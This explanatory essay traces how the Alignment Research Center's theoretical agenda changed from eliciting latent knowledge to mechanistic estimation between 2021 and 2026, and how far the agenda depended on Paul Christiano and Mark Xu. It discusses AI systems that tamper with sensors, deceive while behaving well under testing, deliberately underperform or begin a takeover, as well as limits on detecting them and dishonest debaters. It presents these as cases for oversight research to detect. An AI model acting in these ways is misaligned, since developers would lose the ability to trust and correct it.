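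ARC's researchers also had doubts about much of the theory they might have moved to. Christiano and colleagues thought many questions in alignment theory would "turn out to be subtly mis-posed" or would not help with a solution that scales. They set aside agency, corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) and decision theory, all of which MIRI's researchers studied, and expected to make faster progress by starting with ELK. They were sceptical even of research that took one of ELK's two main difficulties and assumed the other solved. MIRI, by contrast, encouraged such piecemeal work through its problem lists.

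Xu's practical advice also favours working on an existing problem. He recommends having concrete progress to show every few days or weeks, keeping exploration focused on a goal, and avoiding anything that "smells like philosophy" unless it is really necessary. A commenter objected that Charles Darwin would not have met this standard. Darwin spent five years travelling on the *Beagle* with no theory to prove, and later took more than a year to get from seeing how breeders select animals to realising that nature could do the same. Xu presented his advice as one way to do one kind of research. Following it strictly, though, would leave little time for the slow, unfocused reading that often comes before a new agenda.

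However, the method tests solutions, and a researcher can have a good problem but no solution that passes. ARC has been in that position since it began. Christiano also did not ask everyone to apply his standard. He told AXRP that there was room for many people doing different things. In *My research methodology*, he saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical research to go on at the same time.

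Christiano's colleagues could reach different conclusions from the same failure stories, since knowing how a technique could fail in the worst case does not prevent a researcher from building on it. At OpenAI, he mostly discussed the limits of amplification with someone he calls Geoffrey, presumably Geoffrey Irving. Irving was never as worried about them, in part because he wanted something good enough to work in practice.

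The method's effect on ARC's record also depends on how many people used it for long. Only Christiano and Xu were on the permanent staff when ARC published the ELK report. ARC gave later recruits mathematical subproblems. They may have absorbed the founders' standards, but they did not spend years inventing and rejecting alignment algorithms.

David Matolcsi left ARC with a critique but no rival theory. That would fit a method that mainly taught people to refute, but he was already sceptical before he joined. George Robinson contributed to the theorem about random networks before he left, and his MATS projects build on it. Finished results may therefore make it easier for researchers to lead work elsewhere, although Robinson's have also kept him working on ARC's problem.

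## How ARC restated its problem between 2021 and 2026

ARC's researchers began with the problem of getting a model to report what it knows (eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK). By 2026 most of them were trying to calculate a neural network's average output without running it. They had restated the problem several times in between, each time to make it easier to define or test. These changes could help explain why ARC's work produced few independent agendas if people left with expertise in a problem that ARC had dropped, but they explain much less if every version was based on the same idea.

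### Heuristic explanations

Honest and dishonest reporters can give the same answers in training, so in 2022 ARC's researchers turned to studying why a model produces an answer. They wanted explanations that a computer could find and use by itself, even if they were too long for anyone to read. Mathematical proof seemed too strict a standard for large networks, so they turned to heuristic explanations, which are formal arguments that support an estimate without proving it. A later argument can still change the estimate.

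The basic step, the presumption of independence, is to estimate the average of a product *XY* by assuming that E[*XY*] = E[*X*]E[*Y*] until there is a reason to think that *X* and *Y* are correlated. If each equals 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, the first estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If both turn out to be copies of the same input, they always agree, and the estimate rises to 0.1.

Number theorists reason in this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about 5.2 values of *n* in every thousand. But a prime *n* of that size is odd, so *n* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 10.5. *n* also can't be a multiple of 3, so *n* + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which lowers the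 estimate to 7.9. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes bring it to about 6.9, close to the true frequency.

Christiano and colleagues set out the problem of formalising such arguments in their 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. In an appendix they introduced cumulant propagation, the layer-by-layer method that ARC later used in its 2026 theorem on random networks.

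### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In late 2022, ARC proposed using computer-found explanations of a model's behavior for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that look normal but arise for a different reason than usual. Suppose a model often predicts that a smiling face will appear on a camera. It usually does so because it expects a person to be standing there. If it predicts the same picture because it expects someone to tamper with the camera, the usual explanation no longer accounts for the prediction, and the detector should raise an alarm. Developers would not have to translate the model's concepts into human ones, which had been the main difficulty with ELK.

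The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three steps:

1. Define heuristic explanations formally.
2. Find explanations specific enough to separate a real face from a faked picture.
3. Check whether a particular output happened because of a given explanation.

ARC expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months. The second step was the main technical risk, but ARC planned to devote only about 30% of its research to it, because explanations would be easier to look for once somebody had defined them.

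ARC argued that the second step might be feasible. If an explanation needs no more parameters than the model, a computer could search for both in parallel, and finding the explanation would take no longer than finding the model. This argument fails for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a regularity in the grid might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. But such a pattern matters only if it often arises by chance as the simulation runs, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should also find it. ARC's revised conjecture was that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it.

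ARC had no strong argument for this conjecture and no clear counterexample. It also considered a related conjecture, that a computer can efficiently learn to distinguish tampering from honest behaviour from correctly labelled examples of both. If this second conjecture is false, even perfect labels would not be enough to train an honest reporter.

Mechanistic anomaly detection has made little progress since. In June 2026 Winer wrote that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He couldn't say how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues remained optimistic, but the work was mostly "on the back burner" while they tried to understand why models perform well.

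### Low probability estimation

ARC had a second use for explanations, low probability estimation, which did not require deciding whether an output had an unusual cause. The task is to estimate how often a model does something too rare to show up in samples. Even a billion samples have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-billion event.

Developers can also search directly for inputs that trigger the event, but this works badly if the trigger is cryptographic. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a scrambling function, applied to its input, produces one particular string of 30 bits. Finding such an input may be infeasible. The heuristic argument can still estimate the risk without an example, because if the function's outputs look random, the chance of a match is one in 2<sup>30</sup>, or about one in a billion.

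Neyman and colleagues give another example, in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The joint probability is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating it by sampling would take roughly 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total. If all three conditions had the same hidden cause, however, they would not be independent, and the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A useful explanation must therefore account for the correlations that matter.

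In October 2024, Jacob Hilton described anomaly detection and low probability estimation as two applications of the same research. His overview, the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, also listed several open subproblems:

- Capacity allocation: how to direct a limited search towards behaviour that could be catastrophic, since explaining everything a model does would probably be too hard.
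- Cherry-picking: how to keep the search for explanations from biasing the estimates they produce.
- Empirical regularities: how to treat facts that may have no deeper explanation, such as the value of a queen relative to a pawn in chess.

By then ARC had tested low probability estimation on small language models. The results were disappointing, and David Matolcsi left afterward. Hilton later described the team's move from these tests to theoretical work on simpler networks with random parameters.

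### The no-coincidence principle

All of this assumes that an explanation exists. ARC calls this assumption the no-coincidence principle. It holds that if a computation behaves in a way that would be extremely unlikely according to a sensible heuristic argument, some structure in the computation explains the behavior.

Winer uses reversible circuits as an example. A reversible circuit on *N* bits rearranges the 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible inputs. With three bits, there are 8 inputs and 8! = 40,320 ways to rearrange them. If a random circuit behaves like a random rearrangement, it has a one in 40,320 chance of leaving every input unchanged. With four bits, the chance is about one in 21 trillion. If a circuit with many more bits leaves every input unchanged, there should be a reason, such as its second half undoing its first half.

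Under the principle, a heuristic argument can be wrong, as the first estimate for twin primes was, as long as a better argument exists. ARC needs this to hold in every case because its method is worst-case. A dangerous model whose behaviour had no explanation would be a counterexample to the whole approach.

People can study the principle without much interest in ELK. ARC has stated a computational version of it. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a class of wide networks as a promising place to study this version, because their outputs on different inputs are nearly independent.

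The no-coincidence principle does not provide a standard for judging whether an explanation is good, though. Before 2025, ARC's researchers wanted to estimate mathematical quantities from structure, but they had no particular benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough, according to Neyman and colleagues.

### The matching sampling principle

Random sampling became the benchmark. If a network's output has a standard deviation of 1, averaging it over 10,000 random inputs gives a standard error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. According to the matching sampling principle, some method can estimate the same average from the network's structure with a typical error of at most 0.01, using at most a constant multiple of the computation needed for those 10,000 runs.

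The estimator also receives advice, a formal explanation of the network's structure that is not much longer than the network's list of parameters. In Neyman and colleagues' first version of the principle, the advice could just state the answer. They fixed this flaw by requiring the estimator to answer a randomly chosen question about the network. There are far too many questions for the advice to list every answer, so it has to describe something more general.

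Finally, the estimator must be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose a network takes *n* bits as input, its structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, because it keeps the estimate of 0 for unchecked inputs until it finds a reason for the pattern. This could help with a deceptive model, which might behave well on every input its developers try, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

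Neyman and colleagues use an example to illustrate how an estimator under this restriction could match sampling. A circuit with 100 input bits appears to output 1 on 50% of inputs, but the true figure is 49%. With 10,000 samples the standard error is 0.005, so a sampler could barely detect the difference. If the difference arises because several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, the advice can describe the resulting correlations. Alternatively, the output may depend on only 10 of the 100 bits and happen to be 1 on 49% of their combinations. The advice can then list those bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations, which takes about a tenth as many evaluations as sampling.

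The principle would have little practical use if nobody could find the advice, so ARC has a second version in which another process watches the network train and builds up the advice in parallel. This would roughly double the computation needed to train a model. Winer gives a reason not to wait until training is over. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. If a finished network were like that, nobody could read its structure from its parameters, but an observer might still have recorded the structure as it formed during training.

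### What ARC had achieved by 2026

The clearest success is Wu and colleagues' theorem about wide random networks. For a network with *n* neurons in each layer, tracking only means and covariances takes about as much computation as *n* runs of the network, ignoring constant factors, but has a mean squared error comparable to that of *n*² runs. At a width of 256, that means the accuracy of roughly 65,000 runs with the computation of 256. In their experiments, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude.

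The results for rare events matter more for safety. Sampling *N* times is nearly useless for estimating probabilities far below 1/*N*. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method, using about as much computation as *N* samples, sometimes came within 30% of the true value for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N*. If *N* is a million, that is a probability of one in 100 million.

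The method often takes longer than sampling on real hardware, because ARC has not seriously optimised the code. The researchers used their estimates to train one network to imitate another, which worked but did not beat ordinary training. Complicated correlations that the method ignores can also become much more important in trained networks. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimator's advice after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

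ARC has also developed methods for products of random quantities. These methods can be used to estimate the chance that a random direction lies on the positive side of each of many random planes, or the fraction of possible assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

#### AlgZoo

For trained networks, the best test is the collection of tiny models that ARC introduced in *AlgZoo*. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has not managed to explain the next one it studied in depth, which has 432.

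ARC's smallest worked example is a model with 10 parameters that chooses between two numbers. Its output follows a different linear formula in each of several regions. In two of those regions, the weights on the two numbers differ by about one part in 2,000. ARC's researchers used this difference to calculate that the model should make one error in about 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

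They also judge explanations by surprise accounting, which counts the bits of coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. They had to check 14 yes-or-no facts about the size and sign of the parameters (14 bits), four comparisons between weights (4 bits), and two near-equalities (about 22 bits). The total of about 40 bits is plausibly no more than the selection that training applied to the parameters, so they consider the model understood.

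The 432-parameter model finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. Several of them track the largest number so far while leaving out one position. The researchers used that idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it has 22 hidden neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons don't correspond to any of them. They still can't calculate the trained model's accuracy as efficiently as they can estimate it by sampling. Testing the model on 10,000 random lists would measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider matching sampling's efficiency a major research breakthrough.

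#### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC has also sought the public's help through a contest run with AIcrowd, a company that organises machine-learning competitions. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, published between the May paper and Winer's overview of 9 June, ARC promised at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random networks. Entrants receive a network's parameters and try to predict each neuron's average activation more accurately than a comparable amount of sampling would. The first phase, which followed a warm-up round, offered $50,000.

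ARC's methods are known to break down in deeper networks, and the contest targets this weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the methods' mean squared error is at most on the order of (*L*/*n*)<sup>*K*</sup>, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* is the number of neurons per layer, and *K* is the number of orders of statistics the methods track. With *n* = 256 and *K* = 2, going from 4 layers to 32 would make this bound 64 times larger. The contest has included networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons.

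### What someone who left earlier would still know

Winer's overview is the best evidence that knowledge of ARC's plans goes out of date quickly. He wrote that Hilton's October 2024 overview and Matolcsi's 2025 critique both predate the recent progress, and that "a lot of what we now consider central" appears in neither. Hilton's overview was then only 20 months old. If ARC's own staff could no longer rely on it, someone who left ARC when it was published would have been badly out of date.

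Some of the changes removed whole problems. Capacity allocation was on Hilton's list in 2024, and Matolcsi thought ARC could not explain anything interesting without solving it. After returning to ARC in 2026, Christiano wrote that the team no longer seemed to need a solution. He now expected the advice to describe all of a model's learned structure, and the estimator to work out unstructured details if given more time. ARC had also stopped treating the value of a chess queen as a fact that might have no explanation. It now hoped to explain everything that follows from a computation, and to take only facts about outside data as given. Someone, apparently Matolcsi, replied to Christiano that they were "no longer in the loop enough" to engage with the update.

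Other parts of the research lasted much longer:

| Idea | When ARC took it up | Place in ARC's work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | 2022 | Central, usually as "mechanistic estimates" |
| Cumulant propagation | 2022 | Basis of the theorem on wide random networks |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | 2022 | Mostly on hold |
| Low probability estimation | By 2024 | A main intended use |
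| Surprise accounting | By 2024 | Still the test of full understanding, but a lower priority |
| Capacity allocation | By 2024 | Apparently unnecessary |
| Matching sampling principle | 2025 | Main goal |

Some of the apparent change is in vocabulary. ARC says that "mechanistic estimate" means essentially the same as "heuristic explanation" or "heuristic argument", but puts more emphasis on the number produced. The main algorithm behind the 2026 theorem dates from 2022. The refinements to it were new and essential to the result, and ARC says it found them only because it had started trying to beat sampling. Someone who left ARC in 2023 would have known the basic method but not the goal of beating sampling that made it productive.

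ARC has changed what it would do with explanations and how it would judge them, but for four years it has bet that a computer can find them. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the plan rests mainly on two bets. The first, which he considers very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable, because explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. The second bet is close to the conjecture from late 2022 that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model.

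Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months. He also told a reader that ARC's methods can't yet explain even the simplest networks to his standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". ARC's bet is more precise than in 2022, but its riskier half is still largely untested on trained networks.

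This continuity makes it less likely that ARC produced few independent research agendas because its problems kept changing. A departing theorist who accepted the two bets could still have used much of what they had learned. Someone who rejected them, as Matolcsi did, would have had little reason to build on ARC's work even if it had never changed. A former ARC researcher could also take up a problem that ARC has set aside, such as mechanistic anomaly detection, just as Abram Demski continued his research after MIRI's leaders stopped supporting it. None is known to have taken up mechanistic anomaly detection, perhaps because the problem is still too vague to state as a conjecture.

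The vagueness of ARC's goals may have held people back more than the changes to them did. A physicist wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* that ELK made sense philosophically, but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. Until 2025, someone leaving ARC had a broad hope that explanations exist, several possible uses for them and no agreed measure of progress, which is a weak basis for a grant application or a first paper. Christiano left in 2024 and Matolcsi in January 2025, both before ARC had adopted a clearer goal.

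### Whether academics can take over the new problems

The clearer goal might make it easier for people outside ARC to work on its questions. Winer calls research on the matching sampling principle "extremely parallelizable" and suitable for "parcelling out" to academics who know different kinds of function well. Some could extend the result on random networks to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, while others could study Turing machines or systems from condensed-matter physics. Each project would have a definite target, because anyone can check whether a method beats sampling with the same amount of computation.

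This claim is believable for random systems. ARC's examples include logical formulas and the permanents of random matrices, which mathematicians and computer scientists can study without taking a view on deceptive AI. The contest requires even less background, since its rules state the problem and the scoring measures progress. One entrant told Christiano that he had also tried to explain the AlgZoo models and had calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter one from its weights, though his code was private.

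Other parts of the plan are harder to delegate. Developers don't have an exact formula for the inputs people will give a commercial model, so an estimator must learn about them from examples. Suppose *x* follows a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and we want the average of *x*². Using the examples to estimate the mean, then calculating the answer from the formula for a bell curve, is more accurate than averaging *x*² over the examples. If the true mean is 1, it reduces the squared error by about a third. ARC hopes to do the same with far more complicated data, learning about the world from examples while still analysing the model mechanistically. Winer says these problems currently require too much background to divide among other researchers, although he thinks ARC could eventually separate out manageable pieces.

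He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to. Working on it requires a good understanding of both ARC's methods and the wider alignment field, and he thinks few people have both. A theorist with both could find a new problem there, since ARC has spent very little time on it recently. An academic who extends the theorem to another type of network would get much less practice in choosing alignment problems.

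Handing out problems is therefore likely to produce more research outside ARC before it produces independent agendas. A professor who finds a better estimator for random transformers would be working on ARC's problem, as George Robinson is in London. But Vanessa Kosoy began with problems that MIRI had published and later developed her own programme. Some people who take up ARC's new problems might do the same, but ARC has only had problems it could hand out this way since 2025.

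## How far the agenda depended on Paul Christiano and Mark Xu

David Matolcsi worked at ARC for 15 months and says he never fully understood why Paul Christiano and Mark Xu thought its plan could work. If they were mainly the ones who understood the case for the plan, anyone who left would have struggled to defend it to a funder, let alone extend it. Most of the evidence for this comes from Matolcsi, who became a critic. ARC's later record suggests that the argument for the agenda depended on Christiano and Xu more than the day-to-day research did.

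### Three questions Matolcsi could not answer

Soon after joining ARC in October 2023, Matolcsi volunteered to write public explanations of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he recalls noticing "again and again" that he couldn't present them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who had the fullest picture. He published his account only after leaving, and warned that it probably still misrepresented them in places.

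He was blunter in a 2025 discussion of his resignation. When he described ARC's research to friends who knew nothing about it, they usually reached a question he couldn't answer within minutes. He gave three slightly stylised examples:

1. On low probability estimation, his friends doubted that anyone could estimate the chance of a chatbot writing a particular word after a hundred words of reasoning. Matolcsi would reply that ARC only wanted to estimate such probabilities as well as the model "knows" them. They asked what that meant.
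2. On mechanistic anomaly detection, they expected false alarms whenever anything unusual happened. He would explain that a faked camera picture is fragile, because it becomes inconsistent if you leave out some of the actions that produced it. They asked what would happen if the AI built a robot to do the tampering. ARC hoped its explanations would carry over to delegated actions, but he couldn't say how.
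3. On heuristic explanations, they asked what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, what kind of mathematical object such an argument is, and how anyone could explain everything a model does.

Matolcsi says he spent most of his time at ARC asking Xu and Christiano variants of these questions. They answered kindly, and he usually had no reply on the spot. He thought their answers over afterward but never really understood them, and by 2025 he couldn't reproduce them. He joked that ARC could have replaced him with a rock inscribed "Isn't this clearly impossible?" He couldn't tell whether he was bad at following sound arguments or whether people more skilled at arguing had deceived themselves.

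Christiano, one of the two people who might have answered Matolcsi, left for a government job about six months after Matolcsi arrived and was gone for the other nine months. Matolcsi doesn't say how often he could still reach Christiano.

Someone who can't defend ARC's plan will find it hard to continue it elsewhere. A new agenda needs a different problem, though, and researchers can find one without understanding Christiano's thinking. The dependence could still have hindered new agendas, because a researcher who spends most of a year trying to follow two colleagues' reasoning has little time left to develop their own ideas.

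### One round of the argument in public

Part of the dispute, in the comments under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, concerns facts that nothing inside a model can explain. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the words usually appeared together in its training data, and ARC has to accept that as a brute fact. But ARC then needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as another brute fact, since the good behavior could be deceptive.

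One commenter, evidently Xu, replied that ordinary training already makes this distinction. As a model reduces its prediction errors, it learns without being told to memorise "Obama" after "Barack" but to derive "apples fall" and "pears fall" from a general idea of gravity. A search for explanations that closely parallels training should therefore accept the same facts without further explanation. Deception would not be one of them, because a deceptive model produces its behaviour on purpose, through its own reasoning.

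Matolcsi still could not see what would make ARC's search single out scheming. Training can ignore whatever doesn't improve the model's performance, but the search would have to reliably find an explanation for scheming even if scheming makes no difference to performance, while ignoring other phenomena that also make no difference.

This exchange is easier to follow than Matolcsi's description of his time at ARC would suggest. The case for the search fits into a few paragraphs, and he could say exactly where he thought it failed. On this question, at least, the two sides seem to have understood each other's positions, even though they disagreed.

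### Whether he had missed basics or details

Another ARC researcher, who had debated these points with Matolcsi as recently as January 2025, rejected his description of the problem in a comment. Matolcsi's reply referred to both Christiano and Xu in the third person, so the researcher was neither of them. The researcher agreed that either ARC's direction was unsound or Matolcsi had misunderstood something, but thought any misunderstanding concerned a finer detail, since his posts were already several steps into the argument and their conversations had gone further. The researcher took no position on whether his objections were fatal.

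Matolcsi answered with his friends' three questions. If strangers could raise them within minutes, he argued, they had to be basic.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a question that occurs to anyone can take a long technical argument to answer. But such questions matter most for someone leaving ARC, because funders and new colleagues will ask them first.

Jacob Hilton, a senior colleague, thought Matolcsi's posts did a good job of describing ARC's plan, the common objections and the team's usual responses. His judgement suggests that Matolcsi could state the plan accurately, even though he couldn't convince himself of it or word it to Christiano's and Xu's satisfaction. This counts against the idea that only those two knew what the plan was.

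### Hilton's own case for the agenda

Hilton also had his own reasons for pursuing the work. In his reply to Matolcsi, he said the best case for it was an intermediate goal rather than the full plan for aligning a powerful AI. That goal was a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected it to be useful for something, as a complete account of a network's inner workings would be. Low probability estimation and anomaly detection would serve as tests of the framework, and ARC could revise those tests.

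Matolcsi worried most about three of his objections: false alarms in anomaly detection, tiny probabilities that get lost in the noise of an estimate, and brute facts about the outside world. He wrote that Christiano "still seems to think we can resolve all of these issues", and he hoped the team would eventually settle them. Matolcsi's own case for the research did not depend on Christiano being right about this.

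Matolcsi objected that even the modest goal would run into brute facts. After talking to others, Hilton decided that Matolcsi was basically right, because any realistic model with alignment problems will have learned from real data. They could think of only one application that avoided the difficulty, estimating the chance of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and they didn't find it compelling. Hilton still thought it would be easier to define explanations first, but he now wanted ARC to work on both problems in parallel to some extent. Christiano or Xu may have been among the people he consulted, but the argument that changed his view of ARC's priorities came from Matolcsi, a former colleague.

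Hilton had gone into more detail when answering a critic of his October 2024 overview of ARC's research. He warned that opinions at ARC would differ, then listed four versions of its central idea, each more specific than the last.

| Version of the idea | Hilton's view of it |
|---|---|
| Explanations should be mathematical, not stories in words | Comfortable defending it |
| They should also fit ARC's way of counting unexplained coincidences | Quite promising |
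| They should be loosely based on assuming independence | A reasonable best guess, but ARC shouldn't be wedded to it |
| They should meet a more specific list of formal requirements | Probably too specific, and ARC had focused on it too much |

Part of his argument for the first version was that people can only tell stories about concepts they have words for, and a sufficiently advanced AI will have other concepts. He also doubted that something as complicated as a neural network has to be analyzed piece by piece. A simple training algorithm produces all of a network's complexity in small automatic steps, so a similar process might find the explanations. He thought experimental approaches were more promising overall, but many people already worked on them and they might all fail for related reasons.

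Hilton wanted ARC to look for concrete cases that would either persuade outsiders or make its own researchers abandon their intuitions. He also wanted it to follow other theoretical approaches, including some kinds of agent foundations, though he found researchers' intuitions differed too much for them to collaborate easily.

By late 2024, Hilton could defend ARC's agenda, rank its parts and change his mind about them, so someone other than Christiano and Xu had an independent view of it. However, he had worked on alignment at OpenAI before joining ARC, and he has never left ARC. His example shows that understanding of the agenda could spread within the team, but it is weaker evidence that someone new to alignment could acquire that understanding there and use it elsewhere.

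### What happened to the three questions

Dependence on Christiano and Xu would be a stronger explanation if they had had good answers that nobody else could learn. But for at least one of Matolcsi's main worries, there was no answer yet. Revisiting Matolcsi's critique in 2026, Christiano wrote that ARC "didn't really have a clear view in 2025" of how to decide which parts of a model's behaviour to explain. He also agreed that it had been worrying to treat the value of a chess queen as a brute fact. If the queen's value needed no explanation, it was unclear why the model's honesty should need one.

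The matching sampling principle has since answered the first question much better. ARC no longer has to say what a model "knows" about a probability, because the standard is now to match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation.

It also helps with the third question, because an explanation is now advice for an estimator, and a good explanation lets the estimator perform as well as sampling. Neyman and colleagues set this out in a post that does not list Christiano or Xu as an author.

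The second question remains open, and Winer doubts that anyone at ARC can yet say how anomaly detection would work. Christiano has accepted part of the objection about delegation. He wrote in 2026 that if an AI builds another AI, nobody has a guarantee that the new one will be aligned. ARC hopes only to give better methods to whoever does the alignment research, whether human or AI. Matolcsi's trouble with this question therefore probably came from a gap in the plan that a better explanation from Christiano or Xu would not have filled.

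ARC still relies on some unwritten judgement, for example about which estimates count as "mechanistic". Neyman and colleagues say the team has "strong enough opinions" on this to guide its research. Winer offers a partial test, which is to break a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. The pieces must be independent as well as simple. A single neuron can't deceive anyone, but studying neurons one at a time wouldn't help, because deception would arise from how they interact. He thinks this property is weaker than ARC's usual description, and warns readers that his account won't give them a complete sense of the concept. Someone new to ARC would still have to learn it partly from colleagues, but several people could now teach it.

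By the end of 2025, visitors could also explain the main idea to others. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, which a physicist wrote after two weeks there, gives its own version of the example with three independent conditions, for a model with billions of users that might need a failure rate near 10<sup>−30</sup>. It compares the approach to building bridges, where engineers need physical reasons to expect safety and can't just point out that bridges rarely collapse.

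Christiano has also explained the plan to strangers. Under *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked how an unreadable explanation could reveal that a chess program had decided not to play well. He replied that no output would mention "trying", but the estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games. Similarly, a developer could ask for the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, which should jump when a model begins a takeover. The reader restated this and thought they understood. Christiano conceded that the method would miss a takeover that even an investigation wouldn't uncover, and that solving this would take more philosophical work.

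These tests were easier than Matolcsi's, because neither the physicist nor the reader had to defend the plan against a determined sceptic. Matolcsi had also found the answers convincing at first. Christiano still asks for some trust. He says it shouldn't be obvious that good explanations would solve the core of alignment, and he attributes his own confidence to having thought about the subject for a very long time.

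### ARC's research while Christiano was in government

ARC's research does not seem to have needed Christiano to direct it. He was away from ARC's leadership from April 2024 to August 2026. The first months look weak, with disappointing experiments and Matolcsi's departure, but Neyman considered 2025 the fastest year of progress he had seen at ARC.

The post he wrote with his colleagues that November describes three lines of work. Only the work on random networks mainly extends a method that Christiano had helped invent, cumulant propagation, which comes from his 2022 paper with Neyman and Xu.

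The second problem was to estimate the chance that a random direction lies on the positive side of all of a set of random planes. The team's method adds the planes one at a time. After adding each one, it replaces the exact function (1 where all the conditions so far hold, 0 elsewhere) with the best low-degree polynomial approximation. For a typical error of ε, the obvious way to find this polynomial takes a number of steps that grows like 1/ε⁴, whereas sampling needs only about 1/ε². The researchers closed the gap by building the polynomials from a more convenient set of components.

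The third problem concerned networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the final set of weights. Cumulant propagation leaves out some statistics that training could make the largest, so the researchers needed another method. They treated the network as a polynomial in its inputs and stored the coefficients as advice. The estimator can then calculate the statistics it needs from an infinite sum over combinations of those coefficients. As of November 2025, they had made substantial progress on approximating that sum efficiently but had not finished.

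Other people had also developed ARC's ideas. Gabe Wu, a former intern, wrote his undergraduate thesis on a broader family of estimators that model a network one layer at a time. Winer, writing two months before Christiano's return, describes a "flywheel" in which technical results clarified the overall plan and the clearer plan led to more results, so on his account the agenda's direction came partly from the work.

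Christiano still had some involvement, however. He and Hilton were joint senior authors of the May 2026 paper on random networks, and Hilton was the corresponding author. ARC also names Christiano as a contributor in its post about the results. Public sources don't show whether he supplied the decisive idea or only occasional advice. Wu and colleagues attribute their broad conjecture to the November 2025 post and thank Neyman for work that helped inspire the project. Xu is not an author of either the post or the paper, but he may still have been at ARC for part of 2025, so his influence is even harder to judge.

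The comparison with earlier years has other weaknesses. ARC had three permanent researchers in June 2023, including Christiano, while six people signed the November 2025 post, and a larger team should produce more. The post was also a recruitment notice, and its measure of progress was a participant's opinion. Because Christiano was still involved part-time, it is impossible to say how ARC would have done without him. But his colleagues could set a goal, find new methods and publish results while he had a demanding job elsewhere, so ARC's research no longer depended on his daily presence.

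### Who continued Christiano's work at OpenAI

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Others were mostly able to continue his ideas from that period, which is evidence against the view that his way of working made them hard to take up. Reinforcement learning from human feedback became a standard part of training chatbots. Researchers at the nonprofit Ought took up the idea behind iterated amplification and tested whether people could answer a hard question by splitting it into small parts for others to answer separately.

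Debate is the best example of a theoretical idea that lasted. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in the 2018 paper *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person picks the winner. Each objection narrows the dispute to a smaller claim, until the judge can check the remaining claim directly. The judge follows only one line of an argument that may be far too large to read. In an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only short calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. The same judge could settle only problems in the class NP by checking one system's written proof, and NP is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE.

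Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, also worked on debate at OpenAI. In 2020 she and Christiano described a serious difficulty: a dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that an honest opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. Irving kept working on the theory after leaving OpenAI. He, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras published a version in 2023 that reduced the computation an honest debater needs, and another in 2025 aimed at overcomplicated arguments. By then Irving had moved from DeepMind to the UK AI Security Institute.

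Irving's work on debate probably counts as an independent agenda that came out of OpenAI. As with Abram Demski's research on trust, the least certain condition is whether he had his own problem, because Christiano also wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems that outperform them. But Irving is a poor model for a departing trainee, because he was the first author of the original debate proposal and was continuing work that was already partly his. At ARC, the closest equivalents are Neyman and Xu, who wrote the 2022 paper on heuristic arguments with Christiano. Neyman was still at ARC in May 2026, and Xu's later work is unknown.

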